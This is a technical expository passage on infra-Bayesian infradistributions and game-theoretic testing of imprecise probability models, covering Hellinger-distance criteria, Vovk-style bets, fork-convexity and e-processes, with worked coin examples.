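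To avoid this inconsistency, infra-Bayesianism keeps track of how probable each distribution made the observation, and of the reward the agent would have expected otherwise. It does so with a-measures. An a-measure is a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution, λ ≥ 0 is a scale factor and b ≥ 0 is a constant. It gives a reward function f the value λE_μ[f] + b. An infradistribution is a closed, convex set H of a-measures, and its worst-case expectation is the smallest of their values:

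E_H[f] = min { λE_μ[f] + b : (λμ, b) in H }

Normalisation requires a constant reward of 0 to have the value 0 and a constant reward of 1 to have the value 1. By convention, H also contains every a-measure that we can get by raising b in one of its members, which never changes the minimum. An infradistribution is crisp if every a-measure in it, apart from these additions, has λ = 1 and b = 0.

To update, the agent keeps only the part of each distribution that lies on outcomes that are still possible. It adds the expected reward from the excluded outcomes to the constant, and then shifts and rescales the set to normalise it. Write δ₀ for the distribution that gives 0 for certain and δ₁ for the one that gives 1 for certain. In the machine example, P becomes (3/4)δ₀ and Q becomes (1/4)δ₁, with both constants equal to 0. Normalising multiplies both by 4, so the new infradistribution consists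 of 3δ₀, δ₁ and their mixtures. With this infradistribution, a bet of x on 1 is worth

min { 3(1/2 − x), 1/2 + x },

which reaches its maximum of 3/4 at x = 1/4. The agent now sticks to its plan.

The result depends on the reward the agent would have received if the machine had printed nothing. If that reward is 1 instead of 0, the same update gives the a-measures (δ₀, 0) and ((1/3)δ₁, 2/3). The best bet is then a quarter of a dollar on 0, again with a value of 3/4. The agent therefore bets on a different digit in each case, even though the machine, the credal set and the evidence are the same.

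### What in reality fixes an infradistribution?

Kosoy used the infradistribution generated by 3δ₀ and δ₁, with the same bet, in an online discussion with the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who was summarising the theory for his *Alignment Newsletter*. Shah had asked about a sequence in which another agent chooses the odd bits and seems slightly more likely to choose 1. A risk-averse person might make a small bet on 1, while someone with complete Knightian uncertainty about the odd bits would never bet on them. Kosoy replied that a crisp belief never recommends an intermediate bet when the agent values money linearly. At fixed odds, the worst-case gain is proportional to the stake, so the agent should bet everything or nothing. The example with 3δ₀ and δ₁ shows that other infradistributions can recommend an intermediate bet.

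Shah then asked what aspect of reality determines the set of a-measures. It seemed to him that Kosoy had found a set that would rationalise a given bet, when the behaviour should follow from the facts. Kosoy answered that a crisp infradistribution guarantees a certain expected reward if the true distribution is in the set, and nothing otherwise. A general infradistribution gives a lower bound that varies with the true distribution, so Kosoy suggested thinking of it as a fuzzy property, which a distribution can have to some degree.

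The bound follows from the definition. Let V = E_H[f] be the value that the agent computes, and suppose that the true distribution μ appears in H as the a-measure (λμ, b). Since V is a minimum, V ≤ λE_μ[f] + b, and so

E_μ[f] ≥ (V − b)/λ.

In Kosoy's example, let p be the true probability of a 1. The mixture of 3δ₀ and δ₁ that is proportional to the true distribution has λ = 3/(1 + 2p), so the agent is guaranteed a fraction (1 + 2p)/3 of the computed value of 3/4. That fraction is 1 if p = 1, 2/3 if p = 1/2 and 1/3 if p = 0. The bound is exact, because an agent that bets a quarter of a dollar on 1 has expected wealth (3/4)p + (1/4)(1 − p) = 1/4 + p/2.

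Kosoy mentions three classes of infradistribution for which this idea can be made formal with a membership function, which assigns each distribution its degree of membership. Their guarantees weaken in different ways:

| Kind | Condition on the a-measures | Lower bound on E_μ[f] |
|---|---|---|
| Crisp | λ = 1 and b = 0 | V |
| Homogeneous | b = 0 | V/λ |
| C-additive | λ = 1 | V − b |
| Cohomogeneous | λ + b = 1 | 1 − (1 − V)/λ |

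Kosoy's answer doesn't give the membership functions, and the original sequence defines the three classes without them. For homogeneous infradistributions, a natural candidate for a distribution's degree of membership is 1/λ, where λ is the smallest value with which the distribution appears in the set. The degree is 0 if the distribution doesn't appear. For a crisp set, this gives 1 to members and 0 to everything else. In Kosoy's example, it gives (1 + 2p)/3. If two distributions both appear in the set, the degree of a mixture of them is at least the weighted average of their degrees, a property that corresponds to convexity.

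This seems a good account of what the mathematics guarantees, but only a partial answer to Shah. The machine example shows that the a-measures can depend on the agent's rewards as well as on its beliefs about the machine. Two agents with the same beliefs and the same evidence can then assign different degrees to the same distribution, so the degree isn't purely a fact about the world. Another participant in the discussion suggested that Shah's example doesn't need a-measures. An agent can have several crisp hypotheses, some of which make the odd bits partly predictable. It can bet on those bits occasionally and stop if it keeps losing.

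Non-crisp infradistributions have other uses. Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* uses a form equivalent to the cohomogeneous kind for a theory in which the agent is part of the physical world. The theory uses losses instead of rewards. If loss is one minus reward, the a-measure (λμ, 1 − λ) gives a loss of λ times the expected loss under μ, so the constant disappears and leaves only a measure with total mass of at most 1. A hypothesis in this theory is a joint belief about physical states and the outputs of computer programs, so it covers mathematics as well as physics. Appel and Kosoy's regret bounds, by contrast, use only credal sets, and for those bounds a model is either true or false.

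### Why Skeptic can't bet against every infradistribution

The betting criterion needs odds that don't depend on how much Skeptic stakes or how much cash Skeptic keeps in reserve. For a worst-case expectation, this means that

E_H[c + af] = c + aE_H[f]

for every constant c and every a ≥ 0. Crisp infradistributions are exactly those that satisfy this equation. In Kosoy's example, the first quarter of a dollar bet on 1 raises the value of the agent's position from 1/2 to 3/4. A second quarter at the same odds lowers it from 3/4 to 0. There is no single answer to whether even odds on 1 are favourable.

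Applying Skeptic's rules literally doesn't help. If we replace the distributions by the a-measures 3δ₀ and δ₁, the conditions on an allowed payoff S become 3S(0) ≤ 1 and S(1) ≤ 1. Declining to bet means choosing the constant payoff S = 1, which breaks the first condition, but the proof of Ville's inequality requires that Skeptic be able to decline. Skeptic also can't gain on either outcome, and so could never refute the model.

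One way to use betting again is to test one degree of truth at a time. In Kosoy's example, the distributions with a degree of at least 2/3 are those with p ≥ 1/2. They form an ordinary credal set, which prices a ticket on 0 at 1/2. If the same infradistribution applied in every round and 0 kept coming up, Skeptic would grow rich by buying these tickets and so refute the claim that the degree is always at least 2/3. The claim that it is at least 1/3 allows every distribution, so no bet could refute it.

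## Does surviving every bet make a model true?

A false model can survive every bet. Ville's inequality shows that any one Skeptic is unlikely to refute a true model, but some false models are never refuted either. For round-by-round models with finitely many possible outcomes, whether a false model survives depends on the squared distance between the truth and the model in each round, summed over all rounds. If the sum is infinite, a Skeptic who knows the true probabilities becomes infinitely rich. If it is finite, no Skeptic does, unless something happens that the model rules out.

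### How far a model is from the truth

Fix a round and a history. Let p be the true distribution of the next outcome, and let C be the model's credal set after that history. The squared Hellinger distance between p and another distribution r is

D²(p, r) = 1 − Σ √(p(o) r(o)),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o. It is 0 when the two distributions are equal and 1 when no outcome has positive probability under both. Let q be the member of C closest to p, and write D² for the distance between p and q. A closest member exists because C is closed. The model is true exactly when D² = 0 after every history. Appel and Kosoy measure the distance from a distribution to a model in the same way.

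For the interval model [0.4, 0.6] and a coin with bias 0.7, the closest member is 0.6, and D² = 1 − √0.42 − √0.12 ≈ 0.0055. If the bias exceeds 0.6 by a small ε, D² is about ε²/1.92, so halving ε divides D² by about four.

### A bet built from the closest member

Consider the payoff

S(o) = √(p(o)/q(o)) / (1 − D²).

It pays more on outcomes that are likelier under the truth than under q. By convexity, its expected value is at most 1 under every member of C, so Skeptic may buy it at price 1. Let r be any member. For every λ between 0 and 1, the mixture (1 − λ)q + λr is also in C, so it is no closer to p than q is. Moving from q towards r therefore can't increase the sum Σ √(p(o) q(o)), and the derivative of the sum in that direction is at most 0:

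½ Σ √(p(o)/q(o)) × (r(o) − q(o)) ≤ 0.

Rearranging gives

Σ r(o) √(p(o)/q(o)) ≤ Σ √(p(o) q(o)) = 1 − D².

Dividing both sides by 1 − D² shows that S has expected value at most 1 under r.

The formula needs care when q(o) = 0. Suppose o can happen but q gives it probability 0. If some member of C gave o positive probability, moving q slightly towards that member would bring it closer to p, because the square root is infinitely steep at zero. But q is already the closest member to p, so every member must give o probability 0. The model then rules out o, and Skeptic can have an infinite payoff on it for free.

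The argument fails for sets that aren't convex. The model of the strongly biased coin allows only probabilities of heads that are at most 1/4 or at least 3/4. Suppose the coin is in fact fair. With 1/4 as the closest member, the formula gives a payoff of about 1.46 on heads and 0.85 on tails. Its expected value is about 1.31 when the probability of heads is 3/4, so Skeptic isn't allowed to buy it. Skeptic's prices depend only on the convex hull of a set, and the hull here contains the fair coin.

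Under the truth, the reciprocal of S has expected value

(1 − D²) × Σ p(o) √(q(o)/p(o)) = (1 − D²)².

This is below 1 whenever the model is wrong about the round. *The numeraire e-variable and reverse information projection* (Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf, 2024) studies which payoffs are best against a set of distributions for various ways of valuing money. Its theorem implies that no allowed payoff has a smaller expected reciprocal than this payoff. A small expected reciprocal limits the chance of ending up with little money.

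Against the coin with bias 0.7, S multiplies Skeptic's capital by about 1.086 after a 1 and 0.871 after a 0, which is equivalent to spending 13% of the capital on tickets for 1. The fastest-growing bet stakes about twice as much. Log capital rises by about 0.0163 per round on average under S, compared with 0.0216 under that bet.

### A lower bound on Skeptic's capital

Let Skeptic buy this payoff in every round, using the true distribution and the closest member for the history so far. Write Dₜ² for the squared distance in round t. To see how large the capital becomes, imagine a second bettor who bets against the truth and buys the payoff

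√(q(o)/p(o)) / (1 − D²).

Its expected value under p is exactly 1, so the second bettor's capital is a test supermartingale for the true law. By Ville's inequality, it ever reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. But in every round the two bettors' payoffs multiply to 1/(1 − Dₜ²)², whatever the outcome. If the second bettor stays poor, Skeptic must therefore be rich. With probability at least 1 − δ, after every number of rounds n,

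Kₙ ≥ δ × ∏ 1/(1 − Dₜ²)² ≥ δ × exp(2 Σ Dₜ²),

where the product and the sum run over the first n rounds. The last step uses the inequality 1 − x ≤ e⁻ˣ.

Vovk (2007), in *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability*, uses this pair of bets for two forecasters who each name a single distribution in every round. A separate Skeptic bets against each forecaster, and Vovk proves that at least one Skeptic grows rich if the forecasts stay far enough apart. The convexity argument extends Vovk's bet from a single forecast to a credal set.

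For the coin with bias 0.7 and δ = 5%, the bound guarantees a capital of at least 100 after 690 rounds with probability at least 95%. The bound is conservative, since the fastest-growing bet needs less than a third as many rounds on average.

Zhu and Duchi (2026), in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests*, find the same exponent for a different model, in which n independent nonnegative observations come from one distribution with mean at most 1. They build a test from a product of bets that wrongly rejects a true model with probability at most α and misses a false one with probability at most (1 − D²)²ⁿ/α. They also prove that no test with the same error rate can detect a false model with probability above

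α + √(1 − (1 − D²)²ⁿ).

A test therefore becomes useful once the number of observations is comparable to 1/D². In the interval model, for example, 1/D² is about 4,800 for a coin with bias 0.62, and the fastest-growing bet takes about 5,500 rounds to reach 100.

### When the squared distances have a finite sum

The lower bound says little if the squared distances add up to a finite number, because the guaranteed capital then never exceeds a fixed amount. To show that no other bet does better in the long run, we compare the truth with one particular member of the model. After each history, let the next outcome have the distribution q, the closest member of the credal set. This defines a law Q over whole sequences. Since nature may choose freely from the credal set in each round, Q satisfies the model. (A model that ties rounds together might not contain Q.)

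Assume for now that outcomes the model rules out cannot happen. Let Lₙ be the likelihood ratio of the truth to Q, which is the product of p(o)/q(o) over the outcomes observed in the first n rounds. Any payoff S that Skeptic may buy has expected value at most 1 under q, so S·q/p has expected value at most 1 under p. Kₙ/Lₙ is therefore the capital of someone who bets against the truth, and by Ville's inequality it stays bounded with probability 1. So Skeptic's capital can become unbounded only if the likelihood ratio does.

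But the likelihood ratio also stays bounded when the sum is finite. If p and q are close, the log of p(o)/q(o) has a mean of about 4D² and a variance of about 8D² under the truth. A finite sum therefore limits the total drift and variance of the log likelihood ratio, so it converges to a finite limit. Some outcomes may be far more probable under p than under q, but Vovk shows that the chance of such an outcome is at most a constant times D², so with probability 1 only finitely many occur.

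We can also state this result in terms of absolute continuity. Kabanov, Liptser and Shiryaev proved in 1977 that, when Q gives positive probability to every finite history that can occur, the truth is absolutely continuous with respect to Q exactly when Σ Dₜ² is finite with true probability 1. Because Q belongs to the model, Skeptic's capital becomes unbounded with probability 0 under Q. By absolute continuity, this event also has true probability 0. The capital also tends to a finite limit, by the convergence theorem for supermartingales stated in *A characterization of mutual absolute continuity of probability measures* (2024).

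Putting the two directions together gives a criterion for any round-by-round model with finitely many outcomes, provided that no forbidden outcome can happen:

- On runs where Σ Dₜ² is infinite, a Skeptic who knows the true probabilities has capital that tends to infinity, with probability 1.
- On runs where Σ Dₜ² is finite, the capital of any given Skeptic stays bounded, with probability 1.

This combined statement for credal sets is derived here from the convexity argument, Vovk's theorem and the Kabanov–Liptser–Shiryaev criterion. It isn't a theorem in any of the papers named.

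The phrase "on runs where" matters because the distances can depend on the history. Suppose a fair coin decides the first bit. After a 1, all later bits have bias 0.7, and after a 0 they have bias 0.5. The interval model is false by membership, but Skeptic refutes it only on the half of runs that start with 1. On runs that start with 0, the model is wrong only about histories that did not occur.

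### Outcomes that the model forbids

A finite sum isn't enough if the truth allows something the model forbids. Suppose that in the repeated-bit example the kth copy fails with probability 1/(k + 1)². The squared distance in that round is about half this probability, so the sum is finite. The chance that no copy ever fails is

(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)… = 1/2.

On half of the runs, some copy fails and Skeptic refutes the model at once. On the other half, Skeptic never gains anything. The true distribution isn't absolutely continuous with respect to any member of the model, because "some copy fails" has probability 0 under every member and probability 1/2 in reality.

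Larsson and colleagues give the general condition for one round. Every allowed payoff is finite with true probability 1 if and only if the true distribution gives probability 0 to every event that has probability 0 under all members of the set. The finite-sum criterion extends to models that don't meet this condition. For these models, Skeptic's capital stays bounded on the runs where the sum is finite and no forbidden outcome occurs.

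### Why the criterion uses the Hellinger distance

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from q is the expected value of ln(p(o)/q(o)) under p. It equals the fastest growth in expected log capital that a bettor can achieve against q. Its sum can be infinite when every Skeptic's capital stays bounded, even though its link to betting might make it seem the more natural measure of error.

Suppose that, from round 2 on, a complete model gives a 1 in round t the probability exp(−t²), while the true probability is 1/t². The divergence in round t is then close to 1 for large t, so Skeptic's expected log capital grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. However, the chance that no 1 ever appears is again 1/2, and with probability 1 only finitely many appear, so Skeptic's wins eventually stop. Expected log capital keeps growing only because the possible wins become enormous as they become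 rarer. The squared Hellinger distance is only about 1/(2t²), so its sum is finite, as it should be.

This problem doesn't arise when p and q stay within a constant factor of each other. Vovk shows that in that case the log capital a Skeptic can achieve equals the sum of the divergences, up to an error on the order of the square root of the number of rounds. When D is small, the divergence is about 4D², twice the exponent in the lower bound above.

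### Three coins against the interval model

The interval model [0.4, 0.6] is false in every round for each of the three coins below. The fourth column compares each coin's expected number of 1s in the first million rounds with that of a coin whose bias is always 0.6. The actual number of 1s from the 0.6 coin has a standard deviation of about 490.

| Bias in round t | D² in round t | Sum over T rounds | Extra 1s in a million rounds | What happens to the model |
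|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.0055 | 0.0055 × T | 100,000 | Skeptic refutes it quickly |
| 0.6 + 0.1/√t | about 0.0052/t | about 0.0052 × ln T | about 200 | Skeptic refutes it only in the limit |
| 0.6 + 0.1/t | about 0.0052/t² | less than 0.009 | about 1.4 | It survives every Skeptic |

For the coin with bias 0.6 + 0.1/√t, the sum is infinite because ln T has no upper limit. A Skeptic who knows the bias therefore refutes the model under the infinite form of the betting criterion. The fastest-growing bet raises expected log capital by about 0.0208/t in round t, so capital grows roughly as T to the power 0.02 and is typically about 1.35 after a million rounds. Expected log capital reaches ln 100 only after about 10⁹⁶ rounds. By a normal approximation, no strategy has more than about a 6% chance of reaching a capital of 100 within the first million rounds, compared with a limit of 1% under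 a true model.

For this coin, the infinite form of the criterion refutes the model with certainty, but a tester who applies the finite form with a threshold of 100 and any realistic amount of data will almost always keep it.

The coin with bias 0.6 + 0.1/t starts at 0.7 and approaches 0.6 much faster. No Skeptic gains much against it, even one who knows the bias in every round. Expected log capital never exceeds about 0.035, equivalent to a gain of less than 4%. For this coin, an inequality in Vovk's paper that bounds a Skeptic's capital after finitely many rounds puts the chance of ever reaching 100 below 2%. Although the model is false in every round by the membership criterion, more data doesn't help, because almost all the evidence against the model comes from the first few tosses.

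These two drifting coins also illustrate an earlier, less general theorem, which Shizuo Kakutani proved in 1948. It applies when we compare either of them with a coin whose bias is always 0.6, because each coin's tosses are independent. The theorem leaves only two possibilities. If the squared distances have a finite sum, each law is absolutely continuous with respect to the other. If the sum is infinite, some event has probability 1 under one law and 0 under the other, so we could tell from a complete infinite record which coin produced it.

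### What a surviving model gets right

If no forbidden outcome can happen and a Skeptic who knows the true probabilities fails to grow infinitely rich, the squared distances between the true distribution of each round's outcome and the model's credal set have a finite sum. The distances therefore tend to 0, although a surviving model can still be wrong in every round.

Results like this are known as merging of opinions. Bruno de Finetti discussed in 1937 how two people's forecasts can grow closer as they see more of the same data. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that if the truth is absolutely continuous with respect to a forecaster's beliefs, then with probability 1 the forecaster's probabilities for the whole infinite future approach the true ones, uniformly over all events. Philip Dawid later proved a version for individual sequences, in which two forecasters who both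 pass certain statistical tests must come to agree, a principle he called Jeffreys's law. *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2025) describes how Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer applied such theorems to repeated games. If the actual course of play is absolutely continuous with respect to the players' beliefs, rational players eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing strategy alone.

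If the sum is finite with probability 1, the forecaster in the Blackwell–Dubins theorem can be Q, the member of a surviving model built from the closest distributions. For the coin with bias 0.6 + 0.1/t, Q always has bias 0.6. After 10,000 rounds, the probabilities that the coin's true law and Q give to any event in the rest of the sequence differ by at most about 0.001, even if the event depends on infinitely many tosses. For the coin with bias 0.6 + 0.1/√t, forecasts of the next toss also merge, but forecasts of the whole future never do.

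### When the two criteria agree

The two criteria agree if neither the true distribution nor the credal set changes from round to round. The squared distance between them is then constant. If it is 0, the model is true and survives. If it is positive, its sum over all rounds is infinite and Skeptic's capital grows exponentially.

More generally, Skeptic refutes a false model whenever the distance exceeds some fixed positive size in infinitely many rounds, even if those rounds are very rare. Suppose the coin's bias is 0.7 in every millionth round and 0.5 in all others. A Skeptic who knows the schedule bets only in every millionth round and reaches a capital of 100 after about 213 million rounds. But if the bias is 0.7 for the first hundred rounds and 0.5 ever after, the sum stops at about 0.55. A Skeptic who bets during those hundred rounds typically ends them with a capital of about 9 and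 can't profitably bet again. Under the infinite form of the criterion, a finite number of errors doesn't refute a model, provided that no forbidden outcome occurs.

The criteria also differ when we combine models. The intersection of true models is true, but the intersection of models that survive betting may not survive. Suppose the true bias is 0.6 in every round. One model requires the bias in round t to be at most 0.6 − 0.1/t, and another requires it to be at least 0.6 + 0.1/t. Both survive because their squared distances from the true bias have finite sums, but no coin could satisfy both in any round.

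A similar problem is that there may be no most precise surviving model. Suppose the bias in round t is 0.6 + 0.1/√t. The interval [0.6, 0.61] is wrong only in the first 99 rounds, so it survives. So does [0.6, 0.6 + η] for every η > 0, since each is wrong in only finitely many rounds. The only bias in all these intervals is 0.6, and Skeptic refutes that model in the limit. The same can happen with individual sequences. De Cooman and De Bock call a sequence random for an interval if no computable betting strategy of a certain kind makes a gambler infinitely rich on it, and they show that there may be no smallest interval for which a sequence is random. Their examples developed from *Computable Randomness is Inherently Imprecise* (2017), which studies sequences that are nearly, but not quite, random for a constant forecast of 1/2.

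### What Skeptic needs to know

So far, Skeptic has known the true probabilities. Skeptic doesn't need to know them if neither the truth nor the credal set changes between rounds. Skeptic can list all the distributions with rational probabilities, give each an account with a share of the starting capital, and bet from each account as if its distribution were the true one. Some distribution on the list is close enough to the true one for its account to grow exponentially, and Skeptic's total capital is at least as large as that account. Splitting the capital reduces the account by only a constant factor. For independent draws from one fixed distribution, *Power one sequential tests exist for weakly compact P against Pᶜ* (2026) gives a general theorem of this kind, which covers credal sets over finitely many outcomes. It constructs a single e-process that tends to infinity under every distribution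 outside the set, including those arbitrarily close to it.

The same division of capital works if the true law changes over time, as long as the law is on a countable list that Skeptic drew up in advance. Skeptic's capital is then at least a fixed fraction of what someone who knew the law would have. This covers both drifting coins, since Skeptic can put their formulas on the list.

No single strategy refutes a false model for every way the truth might change. Suppose the bits are independent tosses with a hidden sequence of biases, each either 0.3 or 0.7. The interval model is wrong in every round, and a Skeptic who knows the hidden sequence gains log capital at a rate of 0.0216 per round. Now suppose the hidden sequence itself came from tosses of a fair coin. The bits are then indistinguishable from fair coin tosses to anyone who sees only them, and a fair coin satisfies the interval model.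 By Ville's inequality, the capital of any Skeptic who doesn't know the hidden sequence stays bounded with probability 1. So any strategy fixed in advance fails to refute the model for almost every hidden sequence, even though the model is false in every round.

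## Which incomplete models escape bets made one round at a time?

For round-by-round models, Skeptic's long-run success depends on the sum of the squared distances. But a whole-history model can be badly false in every round even though Skeptic can't make money against it with one-round bets. For example, if the model is "the bits are independent, with one fixed unknown bias" and the bits are 010101…, a Skeptic who knows the pattern can predict every bit with certainty but still can't make any money with one-round bets.

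The proof takes a few lines. After any history, Skeptic's next payoff S must have an expected value of at most 1 under every member of the model. A coin with any bias p strictly between 0 and 1 can produce any finite string, so no history excludes any of these biases. Therefore

p·S(1) + (1 − p)·S(0) ≤ 1 for every p between 0 and 1.

The left side approaches S(1) as p approaches 1 and S(0) as p approaches 0, so S(1) ≤ 1 and S(0) ≤ 1. No bet returns more than it costs, so Skeptic's capital never rises above 1 on any sequence.

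A ticket on either 0 or 1 costs its full payout of 1, because the bias might make that outcome almost certain. No single bias makes a long alternating string likely, but the one-round prices don't reflect that.

The same thing happens with real-valued observations. *A Sequential Test for Log-Concavity* (Gangrade, Rinaldo and Ramdas, 2023) considers independent draws from one unknown normal distribution. A very narrow normal distribution centred on x makes the expected payoff close to S(x), so S(x) can be at most 1 at almost every x. A one-round Skeptic therefore can't gain against this model or any larger one.

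### Switching from one law to another

The geometric idea behind these examples is fork-convexity. Take two laws Q and Q′ and follow Q for the first s rounds. Then look at the history x, continue with Q with probability h(x), and otherwise switch to Q′ for the rest of the sequence. If y is a possible continuation of x, the new law gives the whole string the probability

Q(x) × [h(x)·Q(y | x) + (1 − h(x))·Q′(y | x)].

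The switch can happen only after histories that are also possible under Q′. A set of laws is fork-convex if it contains every law built from its members in this way. Choosing s = 0 gives ordinary mixtures, so every fork-convex set is convex. Economists and operations researchers use a closely related property called rectangularity.

The fixed-bias model isn't fork-convex, because tossing a coin with bias 0.3 a thousand times and then switching to one with bias 0.7 gives a law outside the model. We get the closed fork-convex hull by adding all such laws, the laws we can build from those, and their limits.

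In *Testing exchangeability*, Ramdas and colleagues prove that every test supermartingale for a model is also one for its closed fork-convex hull. A one-round Skeptic therefore has no power against any law in the hull. This is because the conditions on a payoff involve only the distribution of the next outcome. After any history, a forked law gives the next outcome either the distribution it has under one of the two original laws or a weighted average of both. So any payoff with expected value at most 1 under both original laws also has expected value at most 1 under the forked law.

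For the fixed-bias model, this hull contains every law on binary sequences. Given any target law, we can choose a bias to match its probability for the first bit, observe that bit, choose another bias to match its conditional probability for the second, and so on. Finitely many switches reproduce the target for as many rounds as we like, and the target itself is the limit of the laws built this way. A Skeptic who bets one round at a time therefore cannot distinguish the fixed-bias model from the empty model, which allows every law.

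If the model is smaller and allows only a fixed bias of 0.3 or 0.7, the same construction gives the round-by-round model with the interval [0.3, 0.7], and Skeptic can refute a coin with bias 0.9. But a fair coin is in the hull, so Skeptic has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching a capital of 100 against it, even though a long-run share of 50% is impossible under both members.

### A separate game against each member

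Skeptic can recover by playing a separate game against each bias p. Each game starts with capital 1 and uses only the odds given by its own p. The same bits settle the bets in every game, and only the lowest capital among the games counts.

Suppose Skeptic expects 010101… and, in the game against each bias p, stakes everything on the expected bit in every round. If the first 100 bits follow this pattern, Skeptic's capital in the game against p is 1/(p⁵⁰(1 − p)⁵⁰). This is smallest at p = 1/2, where it equals 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰. So whichever bias a defender of the model names afterwards, Skeptic has at least this much capital in the game against it.

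The smallest capital across the games is an e-process. If the true bias is p, the smallest capital never exceeds the capital in the game against p, which is a test supermartingale under the true law. Its expected value at any stopping time is therefore at most 1. Applying this bound to the first time the smallest capital reaches c shows that the chance of a false refutation is at most 1/c, as with Ville's inequality.

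The first two bits show how this escapes the one-round limit. After a first 0, the smallest capital is 1, because the game against p = 0 has gained nothing. It rises to 4 if the next bit is 1, and falls to 0 on any other pair. Once a 0 has appeared, the expected value of the smallest capital after the next bit is 4p, which is above 1 whenever p is above 1/4, so the one-round rules forbid the bet. Before the first bit, however, the expected value is 4p(1 − p), which never exceeds 1. A higher p makes the second bit more likely to be 1 but the first bit less likely to be 0, and an e-process can combine both effects.

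If the model has two members, Skeptic needs only two games, one against each. Suppose the members are a fixed bias of 0.3 and a fixed bias of 0.7, and Skeptic correctly believes the coin is fair. Skeptic's log capital then grows at an average rate of 0.087 per toss in each game, so the log of the smaller capital also grows at this rate in the long run.

### When Skeptic doesn't know the pattern

Ramdas and colleagues also construct an e-process that doesn't need to know the pattern in advance. It uses Markov chains, in which the probability of the next bit depends on the current one. Skeptic bets as if the bits came from a chain with two unknown probabilities, those of a 1 after a 0 and of a 1 after a 1, and averages over all their possible values. The weight on each probability θ is the Jeffreys prior, with density 1/(π√(θ(1 − θ))). The e-process after t bits is

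Rₜ = (average probability of the bits under the Markov chains) / (highest probability of the bits under any fixed bias).

Dividing by the highest probability has the same effect as counting only the game with the least money. With n₁ ones and n₀ zeros, a bias of n₁/t gives the highest probability, so the denominator is (n₁/t)^n₁ × (n₀/t)^n₀.

For 100 alternating bits that begin with 0, the calculation goes as follows:

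- The chains give the first bit probability 1/2.
- A 1 follows a 0 on all 50 occasions. Averaged over the prior, this has probability C(100, 50)/2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0796, where C(100, 50) is the number of ways to choose 50 things from 100.
- A 0 follows a 1 on all 49 occasions, which has probability C(98, 49)/2⁹⁸ ≈ 0.0804.
- The numerator is the product of these three numbers, about 0.0032, and the denominator is 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

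The result is R₁₀₀ ≈ 4.06 × 10²⁷, which is about 313 times smaller than the earlier 1.27 × 10³⁰ because Skeptic doesn't know the pattern. The e-process first exceeds 100 at the twelfth bit, compared with the seventh when Skeptic knows the pattern.

In general, the averaging loses a factor roughly proportional to t. This loss is small because Rₜ grows exponentially whenever the long-run frequency of a 1 after a 0 differs from that after a 1. On the sequence 00110011…, both frequencies are 1/2, and Rₜ tends to 0. Detecting this pattern requires chains that use the previous two bits. Skeptic can give chains of every order a share of the capital.

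The method also works on some sequences that don't come from a Markov chain. Ramdas and colleagues simulated 5,000 tosses of a coin with bias 0.1, followed by 5,000 tosses of a coin with bias 0.4. A one-round Skeptic can't detect this kind of switch, but Rₜ rose above 10²⁰. If the second coin continued for ever, Rₜ would fall back to 0. No e-process could then refute the model under the infinite form of the betting criterion, because the model would be wrong about only finitely many tosses.

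### Making the rounds longer

The survey of game-theoretic statistics by Ramdas and colleagues describes another remedy, which is to give Skeptic less information. In the simplest version, Skeptic bets on two bits at a time and sees neither until both are fixed. A bet that pays 4 on 01 and nothing on any other pair has expected value 4p(1 − p) ≤ 1, so Skeptic may buy it for 1. On 100 alternating bits, this single strategy turns 1 into 4⁵⁰ = 2¹⁰⁰, which equals the smallest final capital among the separate games.

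With two-bit rounds, Skeptic can stop only at the end of a pair, and Gangrade and colleagues note that such methods forbid an analyst to use the raw data when deciding whether to stop. The bias can also still change between pairs. Skeptic again gains nothing on 00110011…, because the payoffs on 00 and 11 can each be at most 1. An analyst must also work out what to hide separately for each model, and Gangrade and colleagues know of no suitable choice for testing log-concavity.

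Neither remedy is needed if the model already constrains each round separately. In *Sequential testing of conditionally constrained hypotheses*, Clerico (2026) considers models that impose the same convex constraint on the next observation after every history. He proves that for each e-process, some strategy of one-round bets has at least as much capital at every time on every sequence. With finitely many outcomes, the result covers any model that uses the same credal set in every round, including the interval model [0.4, 0.6], so separate games against the members of such a model can't refute it any sooner than ordinary betting.

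### Events that are null under every member

Ville proved in 1939 that, for a single law, an event has probability 0 exactly when some betting strategy makes the bettor's capital tend to infinity whenever the event happens. *A composite generalization of Ville's martingale theorem using e-processes* (Ruf, Larsson and colleagues, 2022) shows that this equivalence can fail for a set of laws, when e-processes replace the bettor's capital and the event must have probability 0 under every law in the set.

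The problem appears in a variant of one of their examples, where the model is that exactly one 1 will appear, after an unknown number of 0s. Its members are the laws P₀, P₁, P₂, …, where under Pₙ the 1 appears after exactly n zeros. An endless string of 0s has probability 0 under every member. But after m zeros, an e-process can't be above 1, because any Pₙ with n ≥ m gives those m zeros probability 1. So Skeptic has no evidence against the model, however many 0s have appeared.

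The correct condition uses rules that are sure to raise an alarm at some finite time if the event A happens. The false-alarm rate of such a rule is the highest probability, under any member of the model, that it ever raises an alarm. Ruf and colleagues define the inverse capital measure of A as the lowest false-alarm rate that these rules can achieve or approach. They prove in their composite Ville theorem that this measure is 0 if and only if some e-process tends to infinity whenever A happens.

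To prove this, first suppose the measure is 0. We can then choose rules with false-alarm rates of at most 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and let the e-process be the number of alarms so far. Its expected value is at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 under every member, and it tends to infinity if A happens. Conversely, if an e-process tends to infinity on A, then for any c we can raise an alarm when it reaches c, and the false-alarm rate is at most 1/c.

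The inverse capital measure of an event is at least as large as its probability under any member. An event can therefore give a refutation of this kind only if it has probability 0 under every member, but that condition isn't sufficient. In the example with the single 1, the string of 0s has probability 0 under every member, yet its inverse capital measure is 1.

Ruf and colleagues give a less artificial case, using the Cauchy distribution, whose extreme values are so frequent that averages of independent draws never converge. Their model contains every version of this distribution with the extremes cut off at some level. The averages converge under each member, so divergence has probability 0. But any finite number of draws from the full Cauchy distribution look like draws from a version with a very high cutoff, and the inverse capital measure of divergence is again 1.

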